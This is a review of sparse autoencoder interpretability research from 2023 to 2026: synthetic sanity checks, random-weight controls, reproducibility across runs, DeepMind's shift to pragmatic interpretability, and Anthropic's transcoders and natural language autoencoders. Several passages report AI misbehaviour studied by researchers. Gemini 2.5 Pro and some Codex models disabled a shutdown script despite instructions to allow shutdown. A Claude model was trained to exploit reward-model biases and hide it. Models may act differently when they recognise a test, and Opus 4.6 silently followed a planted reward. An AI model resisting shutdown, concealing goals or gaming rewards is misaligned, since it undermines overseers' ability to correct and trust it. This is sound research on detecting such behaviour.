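Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a much larger test with a known answer. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation as

x = Σ b_i c_i f_i

where f_i is a feature's direction, b_i is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and c_i is its strength. About 20 features were present at a time. The researchers gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so it had the right settings from the start, which nobody can arrange for a real model. They then compared each true direction with the closest decoder direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

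When all the features were equally common, TopK SAEs recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 feature directions, counting a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a match. In a more realistic version, where a few features were common and most were rare, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of which were among the most common.

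An SAE can reconstruct activations well without recovering the true features, partly because common features dominate the average error. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 9% of features account for nearly 60% of all feature activity, so an SAE can miss the rest and still have a fairly low average error. But SAEs also failed when all features were equally common, and the cause there must be that wrong directions can combine to give the right sum.

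In the triangle of three directions in a plane, d1, d2 and d3 add up to zero, so d1 = (−d2) + (−d3). If only one feature is present at a time, an SAE that has learned the opposite directions, −d1, −d2 and −d3, can rebuild every activation perfectly by using two latents instead of one, although none of its directions is close to a true one. Only the sparsity requirement favours the correct directions, and it no longer does so if the SAE may use two latents. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, there are far more such combinations.

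The recovery rates depend heavily on how researchers build the data. Matryoshka SAEs were among the failures in this test, but they matched the true features best on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic benchmark, which has more dimensions and hierarchies of features. So the 9% doesn't estimate how many of Gemma's or Claude's features an SAE finds. TopK did recover nearly everything in the simpler version, so the test wasn't impossible. In the harder version, TopK found about five times as many features as its rivals without explaining more of the variance, so comparing the designs by variance explained would not have revealed the difference.

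### SAEs with random parts

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with controls that they had prevented from learning properly. The controls should do much worse if the standard scores measure whether an SAE has learned the model's features. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In one group of controls, they froze the decoder directions at their random starting values. In a second, they froze the encoder directions, so chance largely determined what each latent responded to. In a third, they let the decoder directions move but kept their cosine similarity to the starting values at or above 0.8.

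| BatchTopK SAEs, 160 active latents | Variance explained | Probe on one latent (accuracy) | Probe on five latents (accuracy) | Editing one fact about a city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In the editing test, changing the latents should make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language. In another test, a language model wrote a description of each latent and used it to predict which passages would activate the latent. Its predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained SAE and 88% accurate for the SAE whose decoder stayed near its random starting values.

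Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their controls match trained SAEs, but no single control does so on every measure. A probe that guesses would have an accuracy of 0.5, so the drop from 0.85 to 0.72 on five latents is large. Across several designs, layers and models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

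The control that did best is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 along a direction learned in training, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically overlap by only about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 can reflect substantial learning. But when the researchers raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which cuts that component to about 0.3, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the single-latent probing score to 0.64.

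Noise makes small gaps hard to interpret. Chanin scored one unchanged *Gemma Scope* SAE five times, varying only the random seed of the evaluation. Judging by the spread, two single scores on the one-latent probing test must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, which is slightly more than the gap between the trained SAE and the one with a random decoder. Chanin also compared four similar SAEs across three training runs, and on several measures a different SAE scored best in each run. Tests this noisy could easily miss a real advantage of trained SAEs, though they also can't show that one exists. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

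### SAEs on untrained language models

A random direction in Gemma's activations may pick out readable passages because Gemma has learned to represent similar texts in similar ways. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ruled this out by randomising the language model instead of the SAE. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers of similar size, and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. They also tested the original untrained versions of the models.

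To score each latent, a language model read a description of it and judged whether marks in a passage correctly showed where it fires. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The random versions of the smallest models scored lower than the trained ones, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier result on a one-layer model. As a further control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

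SAEs may find interpretable latents in untrained models because the text itself is sparse. A word such as "serendipitous" is rare, and even an untrained model usually starts from the same vector each time the word appears. If the input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change but the sparse list z stays the same, so an SAE can still find it. A latent for "serendipitous" will be easy to describe, but it reflects the text rather than anything the model has learned. In toy experiments, random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

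The SAEs did differ in later layers, where latents from trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of abstract concepts, while latents from random models mostly responded to one or a few. The usual score doesn't measure this difference. Heap and colleagues say they aren't claiming that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models, and they cite work on chess in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Still, their result weakens the argument, common since 2023, that latents must be the model's features because a language model can describe them well.

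### Training the same SAE again

If an SAE finds the features a model actually learned, its random starting values shouldn't matter much. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs with about 32,000 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M, using different random starting values but the same data in the same order. They paired the latents of the two SAEs to maximise total similarity, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its partner's. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

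The share of latents unique to one SAE fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of the others. Some of these were easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher who trains a single SAE is therefore probably missing concepts that would appear in another run.

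This doesn't prove that the unshared latents are wrong. If a model has many more features than an SAE has latents, two SAEs could each find a different correct selection. But Paulo and Belrose found that overlap decreased as they added latents, the opposite of what one would hope for if larger SAEs were filling in a common list. Longer training increased the overlap, and so did the older ReLU design. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had reported that more than 90% of latents recurred, using smaller ReLU SAEs. (Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that all the *Gemma Scope* SAEs had started from the same random seed, so similarities between them may partly reflect their shared start.)

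In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2 to see which latents recur. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other runs, but many stable latents recurred in almost every run and a smaller, unstable group in almost none. Removing a given number of stable latents harmed the model's predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned word fragments in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable ones.

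The unstable latents weren't pure noise, because although the individual directions changed between runs, together they covered much the same part of activation space. Similarly, two people can correctly describe every position on a map, one using north and east and the other using north-east and south-east. If a concept occupies a plane rather than a line, SAEs may end up with different axes for it in each run. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new SAEs from the latents that recurred most often across runs. After brief further training, these reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary SAEs.

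Leask and Bussmann (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, add that latents can often be broken down further. An SAE trained on another SAE's decoder directions split a latent for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", and neither the original latent nor its parts are obviously the right unit of analysis.

### One direction that distorts the scores

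In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026), Delisle and Tan traced some of these problems to massive activations, the enormous values that a few entries of a language model's activation vector take at certain tokens, often the first in a text. These values help the model's attention mechanism, but they also mean that a single direction can account for most of the variance. In the middle layers of the ten models they tested, that direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of it.

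This greatly inflates the variance explained. Suppose one direction carries 97% of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it perfectly, but misses 20% of the remaining variance. The unexplained fraction is 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.006, so the SAE appears to explain 99.4%. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

The same direction distorts rankings of latents by importance. A TopK SAE can reconstruct it with one well-aligned latent or with dozens of partly aligned ones whose components in other directions cancel out, and the set differs between training runs. Removing one of these partly aligned latents leaves components that no longer cancel, which damages the model's predictions and makes the latent look important. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents ranked most important had no match in another training run, compared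 with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random.

The proposed fix is to subtract the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside the dominant direction fell by 34% in Qwen but by less than 5% in the other models. For an existing SAE, leaving the partly aligned latents out of the ranking works about as well. Training a TopK SAE with an added penalty on the latents' values also made the top latents recur, because partly aligned latents need larger values to have the same effect. Designers had moved away from that penalty in 2024 because it caused shrinkage.

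Most of the earlier negative results still hold after the correction. The partly aligned latents make up only about 1% of those in use, and the share of all latents that recurred between runs was still only 44% to 68% with the correction. Accuracy on four probing tasks changed by less than one percentage point on average in every model. The correction helped with one kind of intervention, changing whether a model prefers "is" or "are". The success rate rose from 0% to between 2% and 38% on three models but did not change on Gemma 2 2B.

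Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests, the main comparison on 113 probing datasets and *AxBench* all used Gemma 2 models, which were the least affected of the ten models. Their most important latents already recurred in about 90% of runs. Delisle and Tan therefore give good reason to distrust the variance explained and the importance rankings reported for models such as GPT-2 and Qwen, but little reason to expect that SAEs would have beaten the probes.

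### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses. Leask and Bussmann suggest either looking for other methods to find the basic units or choosing the SAE size that suits the task. This is close to Marks's view of SAEs as a kind of clustering. A shop that groups its customers by what they buy may get different groups each time it runs the program, but it can still learn from one of those groups that many of its customers are new parents. It can check that finding without proving that "new parents" is a natural kind of customer.

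The argument works best for the use that *Position* recommends, discovering concepts that nobody has specified. If a latent suggests that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks, researchers can test the idea on new headlines, and whether another SAE would have had the same latent doesn't matter. They would still need to show that training the SAE was worthwhile, for example by checking whether an SAE with random parts suggests equally good ideas. Korznikov and colleagues' four measures don't cover this.

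An SAE is much less useful for ruling out a danger. If no latent for deception fires on a conversation, a more specific latent may have absorbed the concept, or the SAE may have missed a latent that another training run would have found.

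## Google DeepMind's own review of its SAE research, December 2025

Google DeepMind's interpretability team deprioritised basic SAE research in March 2025. On 1 December it published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025), a longer account of what it thought it had done wrong. The paper uses the team's SAE work as a case study and sets out the rules the team now follows. The team had also dropped its older ambition of fully reverse-engineering language models. In response to the likely objection "Aren't You Just Giving Up?", it conceded that in a strictly technical sense it was.

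### What the team learned in 2024

The team took up SAEs because they might turn any activation into a form that people can read, which would have made many other problems in interpretability easier. Looking back, the researchers felt they had learned little about whether SAEs could do this during the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared in October 2023. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), a talk from about the same time, Nanda said much the same of the first half of 2024. The team published the Gated SAE during those months and must have done much of the work behind the JumpReLU SAE and *Gemma Scope*.

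The researchers saw some progress, as SAEs had kept working on frontier models and new designs had lowered the reconstruction error for a given number of active latents. But the researchers now thought they had made "significant tactical errors" and would have progressed much faster if they had judged SAEs by what people could do with them.

The team had to interpret drops in reconstruction error, say from 15% to 10%, without knowing how low was low enough or what an SAE with 10% error would be good for. Zero error would have been easy to interpret, because an SAE that rebuilt every activation exactly from a few readable latents would have been what the team was looking for. But nobody expected that, and the team saw no sign that the remaining error would go away.

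Suppose, for example, that an activation has a squared length of 100, and the direction for harmful intent contributes 1 of that. One SAE fails to reconstruct 15 of the 100 but keeps this direction. Another, with as many active latents, misses only 10, but that 10 includes the entire harmful-intent direction. The second SAE looks better on the chart, even though it is useless for detecting harmful requests. The team points out in a footnote that real errors do contain concepts, since larger SAEs pick up concepts that smaller ones had left in the error.

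The chart also couldn't include rival methods such as linear probes, which don't reconstruct activations and so have no reconstruction error to plot. Someone using it to compare SAEs with one another could keep improving them for years without finding out that a probe did the job better.

The team learned far more from practical tasks. It had predicted that probes on a few SAE latents would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The team mentions one exception, a study in which SAEs seemed better for detecting personal information, though they did worse than the alternative when all the data was in English.

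Such tests would probably have been informative even in early 2024. Supporters could have blamed any failure on immature SAEs, but newer designs hardly improved on those from 2023 in the comparison on 113 datasets. *Gemma Scope* didn't exist yet, so the team would have had to train suitable SAEs first, though it could have used fairly crude ones.

### Proxy tasks, simple methods and two weeks

The team says it aims to help bring about a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks. For a focused project, it now picks an intermediate goal, which it calls a North Star. Researchers usually can't test this goal directly because it concerns future models, so they choose a measurable task on today's models to stand in for it, called a proxy task.

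One project the team supervised addressed the problem that training data can contain a misleading cue nobody can remove. Its North Star was to control what a model learns from such data. For the proxy task, the researchers used data in which every example contained the cue, and tried to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. Several ideas failed before they found that removing the unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training worked. The task had a clear outcome, so they could tell which ideas failed and which succeeded.

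In the team's view, a proxy task is good if success on it would make a researcher believe the North Star was closer. Reconstruction error fails this test because the team couldn't name a goal that a lower error would bring closer. A proxy can also mislead researchers who optimise for it too hard. A lie detector that reacts only to open admissions such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and miss strategic deception. The team says its proxy tasks are close to what it had earlier called downstream tasks, but it prefers the word "proxy" as a reminder that the task isn't the real goal. It ties each task to a North Star because a finding can be true without being important.

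The next rule is to try simple methods first: prompting, steering, probing, or reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The team's example is a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems on a computer and learned that it would be shut down before it could finish them. It could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did so even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or accept the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and they stopped there. (The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification, so confusion may not explain every case.)

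The team says it would still welcome a complicated method that verifiably works on an important task, even if it came out of ambitious reverse-engineering. But it wants researchers to establish first that the standard methods fail and why, and then to compare any new method with them. By this standard, the 2024 work on activation rules began too early, because no one had yet identified a task that needed a better SAE.

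Researchers may also explore without a task in mind, but only for a limited time. The team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction is working, though slow experiments may need longer. At the end, the researchers look for a task that would confirm what they think they have found. A prediction about the effect of an intervention, for example, is enough. If they can't find a task, the team advises them to move on or extend the deadline once.

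The team also wants evidence that makes sense to someone who doesn't believe in the method. If a latent affects the model's output and seems, from the passages that activate it, to represent awareness of being tested, the team considers that weak evidence. It considers the evidence stronger if a steering vector made from prompts about testing changes how often the model resorts to blackmail.

### What the team still wanted from SAEs

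The review describes SAEs as "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery", meaning they can find things nobody had thought to look for. When researchers already know what they want to study, the team recommends building a dataset for it instead of using SAEs. Nanda made the same distinction in his talk, and in an interview with 80,000 Hours that year he called himself "a big convert to probes". As a further example, the team cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a steering vector from one pair of prompts suppressed the model's awareness of being tested and SAEs did no better.

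The review's best example of discovery comes from Javier Ferrando and Oscar Obeso, whom the team supervised. While using SAEs to study why models make up facts, they found latents that seemed to fire depending on whether the model knew facts about a person or thing. Steering with these latents could make the model invent an answer when it would otherwise have said it didn't know, or claim not to know the answer to an easy question. The team found this convincing because the search that led to the latents had made no reference to refusing to answer. The steering effect alone would have been weak evidence, since many steering vectors might disrupt a model's "I don't know". The team also credits SAEs with helping to find the hidden objective in Marks's game, and cross-layer transcoders, a related method, with showing that a model plans ahead.

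These cases show that SAEs can suggest good hypotheses, but not how often they do so or whether a method requiring fewer resources would have suggested the same ones. The team doesn't claim otherwise. It says it deprioritised SAE research because the method "didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's levels of investment", which is a judgement about how many people should work on it.

The DeepMind team still welcomed SAE research aimed at a goal such as finding evidence that a model is scheming, for example in more games like Marks's. They warned that many people already worked in this area, and that newcomers could make a difference much more easily by studying models that reason at length. Lewis Smith, a co-author of the review, also joined Nanda in supervising a project that used SAEs to analyse text.

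### Gemma Scope 2

Three weeks after the review, on 22 December 2025, the team released its largest collection of SAEs so far. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* (2025), it repeated that it had deprioritised basic research on such tools, but hoped this set would be useful to others. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that they were responding to a surge of work that used SAEs to study model behaviour and trace computations through several layers. They were also encouraged by the quality of outside research using the first *Gemma Scope*.

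The release covers all ten Gemma 3 models, a base and a chat version at each of five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has SAEs at three places as well as transcoders. The largest SAEs have about a million latents. The release also includes crosscoders that span four layers and, for the two smallest sizes, cross-layer transcoders that cover the whole model.

The SAEs use the JumpReLU rule with a new sparsity penalty. If n latents are active on a token and the target is n*, the main loss is

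loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ · (2/n*) · (n − n*)²

This penalty pulls the number of active latents towards the target from either side, whereas the older one always pushed it down. With a target of 50, tokens with 40 and 60 active latents each add 4λ. The team also used a version of Matryoshka training to reduce absorption. They penalised latents that fire too often, which removed every latent active on more than 10% of tokens.

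Several changes address problems with the first collection. The team finetuned the chat models' SAEs on conversations with replies written by the Gemma models, instead of on ordinary text. Unlike the first collection, this one includes SAEs trained from different random seeds for some settings, so that others can check which latents recur across seeds.

The team evaluated the new SAEs largely by the measures it had just criticised. McDougall and colleagues report reconstruction error at different levels of sparsity, how often latents fire, and how well a language model can describe them. They acknowledge that researchers don't agree on any reliable measure of an SAE's quality. None of their evaluations compares the SAEs with a simple baseline on a practical task, so someone choosing between these SAEs and a probe in 2026 would still have had to run that comparison. They list finding such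 tasks among the open problems for users of the release.

The rest of the list fits the review. McDougall and colleagues want people to use SAEs to debug strange behaviour, trace computations and measure how much SAEs miss, and say they are "less excited" about new SAE designs. Outside researchers have used the collection, for example in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). Members of the team also examined other methods critically. In March 2026, Arya Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda published a post titled "Current activation oracles are hard to use", which is cited in *Retrieval is Enough* (2026). Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

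### The case for curiosity

Some commenters on the review thought the change was overdue, and one blamed the delay on a culture of "genius worship". Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to the reasoning behind the change. He thought that asking which work will have the most impact, or prove useful within ten years, steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. He argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them.

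Ngo counted interpretability as one of only two parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him, and wanted more research that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence. Rohin Shah, of Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from less ambitious, engineering-like work, and that Ngo's idea of engineering included much of what most people call science.

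The team had expected this kind of objection and answered it in an appendix. It accepted that undirected research might produce the largest breakthroughs and that a two-week limit might sacrifice some of them. Its members disagreed about how much weight to give this, but agreed that some of the field should do undirected research. They thought too many researchers already did, because they enjoy it, and that one more researcher would therefore do more good by being pragmatic. They also said that researchers could simply use the two-week mark to decide whether to continue.

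This reply depends on how many people do each kind of work. The team had only an impression of those numbers and admitted that it was hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering was overcrowded. The reply also depends on how soon AGI arrives, which the team thought might plausibly be within two to five years, so it gave priority to work that would be useful by then. A researcher who expects AGI to take thirty years has less reason to give up a slow project.

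David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, defended curiosity with a different example in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). Venetian craftsmen had perfected glass for spectacles, and Galileo used it to build telescopes that could spot distant ships. He then pointed one at the sky, for no practical reason, and saw the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo had hoped to shed light on the great scientific questions of his day, and Bau agreed and revised the text. The corrected example fits the team's rules fairly well, because Galileo began with a tool that already worked, had a question in mind, and was sketching the moon within months of first hearing about the telescope. Darwin's work is harder to reconcile with the rules, because he spent about twenty years on his theory before publishing it.

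The review reports a more recent challenge from Jack Lindsey, who leads a small interpretability team at Anthropic and finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not for guiding the research. One project he supervised spent a month or two without a clear goal before it found a direction in activation space tied to the model's usual assistant persona. The DeepMind team accepts that the project might have led nowhere if the researchers had insisted on a proxy task from the start. They attribute its success partly to good judgement and partly to early access to new frontier models, where there is a lot left to find, and don't expect most readers to have the same advantages.

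The debate continued beyond the comments. Leo Gao, who was first author on OpenAI's 2024 SAE paper, wrote *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, and *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) argues that each camp is right about something important but also misses something. The team's experience with SAEs is weak evidence for either side. For much of 2024 it worked to improve a number without knowing what the number meant, which is very different from the open-ended curiosity that Ngo was defending.

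## Anthropic's continued investment and its change of priorities, 2025 to 2026

In March 2025, the month Google DeepMind deprioritised basic SAE research, Anthropic published two pieces of work that relied on breaking a model's activity into sparse parts. One was the game Marks raised with Nanda, in which researchers had to find a model's hidden objective. The other was a method for tracing how latents affect one another as the model produces an answer. Anthropic kept using both. In 2026 it also introduced a tool that describes activations in sentences instead of latents, and by the end of that year its interpretability team no longer treated breaking models into parts as its main job.

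### A model with a hidden objective

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) returns to the game and describes how Marks and his colleagues built the model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper. The paper lists 52 biases of reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. Some are harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and some are not, such as a dislike of telling people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it did so.

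A player notices odd behaviour, such as chocolate in an omelette, and wins by finding the single motive behind all of it, which is to do whatever the model expects a reward model to score highly. Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic later had AI agents play the game. The agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents.

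That difference suggests the SAE had been helping agents by leading them to informative documents. Suppose an agent gets the chocolate omelette example, looks up which latents were active, and reads the training passages on which one of them fires most strongly. If one of those passages discusses the Oxford paper, the agent learns the answer from reading it. A search tool that finds passages by meaning could have turned up the same document, which is why Marks came to see semantic search as a good rival to SAEs here. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents only the pretraining documents and a search tool, the agents often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford material almost at once.

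Searching the training data works only for someone who has it, and only if it contains examples that point to the cause of the model's bad behaviour. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, notes that the data behind a real model's bad behaviour might be extremely rare, or no particular data might be responsible. An SAE that depends on having been trained on the right documents would fail in the same cases.

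### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE copies an activation, so its latents describe what a model represents at one point but not how it got there. Transcoders address the second question. As nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, explains, a transcoder usually reads the activation that enters an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, and learns to predict the activation that comes out. If x goes in and y comes out, then

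f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

y′ = W_dec f + b_dec

and training reduces ‖y − y′‖² while keeping few latents active. The equations are nearly those of an SAE, but the target is y instead of x, so the latents have to stand in for a step of the model's computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent can also contribute to the outputs of later layers. A concept that persists through the model then doesn't need a new latent in every layer.

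Replacing the MLPs with latents lets researchers estimate how much each latent contributes to later ones. If a latent has the value 2 and its decoder direction has a dot product of 0.6 with a later latent's encoder row, it adds 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 to the later latent's input. An attribution graph maps these contributions for one prompt, from the words of the prompt to the word the model predicts.

In Anthropic's best-known example, Claude Haiku 3.5 was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and represented possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", before it began writing the next line.

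A second example comes from the pre-release safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Auditors noticed that the model sometimes ignored surprising tool results. In one test, they gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, asked it to solve the problem by running code, and rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy.

At least two explanations were possible. The model might have read the tool's result, 492, and decided to mislead the user, or it might have worked out the answer itself and relied on that. The attribution graph supported the second explanation. Latents for "ends with 91" were active while the model was reading the question, before it called the tool. Its final answer drew on both results, but more strongly on its own. A probe for deception could have flagged the answer, but it wouldn't have shown where the 491 came from.

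Each graph describes only one prompt, but the larger goal was to describe a model's computation in a way that holds for every prompt. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain an obstacle that would remain even with a perfect list of features. Multiplying a latent's output direction by a later latent's input direction gives a fixed connection between them, called a virtual weight. But the directions overlap, so unrelated latents are also connected. In the earlier example of three directions in a plane, a latent that writes d1 has a virtual weight of −0.5 to a latent that reads d2, even if the two concepts are unrelated.

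In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found many virtual weights between latents that were never active together in millions of tokens. They suspected that these connections were only interference, but had no trained model where they could identify such weights and measure their effects. Turner, Wu and Batson therefore returned to a one-layer language model, the scale at which Anthropic had started in 2023. Their paper appeared in August 2026, so Anthropic was still publishing basic research on decomposition a few months before it announced its change of priorities.

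### Steering with a pair of prompts

In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned earlier, SAEs were no better than a simple steering vector at suppressing the model's awareness of being tested. Auditors suppress this awareness because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how auditors steered Opus 4.6 away from the idea that it was in a test. The auditors ran the model on a prompt stating that it was being tested and on a matched prompt without that statement. They took the difference between the activations at every layer and subtracted a small multiple of it. The model generally stayed coherent when the amount subtracted was about a tenth of a typical activation's length.

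In his talk on pragmatic interpretability, Nanda said that ambitious reverse engineering had been useless in one such case, and that what worked was to "subtract the difference in activations on a single pair of prompts". He added that the work had only recently become possible, because earlier models were not capable enough to show such behaviour.

As in *AxBench*, the people using the tools already knew which concept they were looking for, so the case provides less evidence about audits in which nobody yet knows what is wrong.

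### Replacing latents with sentences

Anthropic developed natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for those audits and published the method in May 2026. Kit Fraser-Taliente devised it while on a fellowship at the company. Subhash Kantamneni, who had led the comparison of probes on 113 datasets, was another of the three lead authors, and Marks and Lindsey were co-authors. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed something similar in 2023, and a researcher named Chalnev independently developed a closely related method at about the same time as Anthropic.

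An NLA is an autoencoder whose middle layer is a piece of writing. Researchers start with a language model that they leave unchanged, the target, and record its activations at one layer. They then train two modified copies of it. The activation verbalizer turns an activation h into a text z, and the activation reconstructor turns the text back into an activation h′:

h → z → h′

loss = ‖h − h′‖²

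The loss is the same reconstruction error as in an SAE. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with an instruction to describe a vector, and the activation replaces the numbers that would normally represent one of the prompt's words. The reconstructor receives only the verbalizer's text. It consists of the model's layers up to the one where h was recorded, plus a final linear step that produces h′.

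Gradients can't pass through a choice of words the way they can through an SAE's latents, so the verbalizer learns by trial and error. In the version for openly available models, it writes several texts about the same activation, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from each. If the errors are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, training makes the first text more likely and the third less likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same texts to reduce its errors.

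The verbalizer writes nonsense at first, because it has never had an activation from the middle of the network as its input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one, then trained both modules on these lists. The lists were guesses, and any bias in them could carry over into the NLA. After this training, the NLA explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. The trial-and-error stage raised that to between 60% and 80%. Anthropic's SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet had explained at least 65%, though that was a different model.

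| | SAE | NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | A few active latents from a fixed set | A text of up to about 500 tokens |
| Training signal | Reconstruction error and sparsity | Reconstruction error and a penalty on drifting from the starting model |
| Where the meaning comes from | People or language models compare the passages that activate a latent | The text states it |
| What computes the reading | One multiplication and a simple activation rule | A whole language model |
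| Main way to mislead | Missing, split or absorbed features | Invented claims |

Like SAEs, NLAs don't require anyone to name a concept in advance, which is what people such as McGrath had valued most about SAEs. But they have no fixed list of directions that researchers could hope to check in full. They also don't assume that an activation is a sum of directions, so they may be able to pick up information that a model stores in some other form.

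Written descriptions also help with questions that researchers can't yet state precisely. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. NLA texts mentioned the foreign language long before the model switched to it. In one conversation, the texts referred to Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when vodka was replaced with champagne. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had a prompt translated into English but a reply left in the original language. They searched for such examples and found them.

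Fraser-Taliente and colleagues contrast this with activation oracles, which answer specific questions about an activation. Nobody would have thought to ask an oracle whether the model believed the user was Russian, and if someone had, the question itself could have prompted the oracle to say yes.

### Is the text about the activation?

Even when the reconstruction error is low, the text can be false or mean something other than what it appears to mean. The two modules could develop a private code, with the verbalizer encoding information in its choice of words. This was a real risk, because some early runs without the preparatory stage had produced garbled text while the reconstruction continued to improve. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by paraphrasing the texts, changing the order of their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly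 worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

The researchers also tested whether editing the NLA's text changed the model's behaviour to match. For the rhyme about the carrot, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the text and changed related words such as "carrot" and "habit". They ran the old and new texts through the reconstructor and used the difference between the two activations as a steering vector. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" as its rhyme, and its most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new endings were odd.

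That result has a weakness, since a vector made from a text full of the word "mouse" might just make "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line of code in its instructions that gave a reward for even numbers. The model nearly always replied with an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, the model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit named no number. The behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

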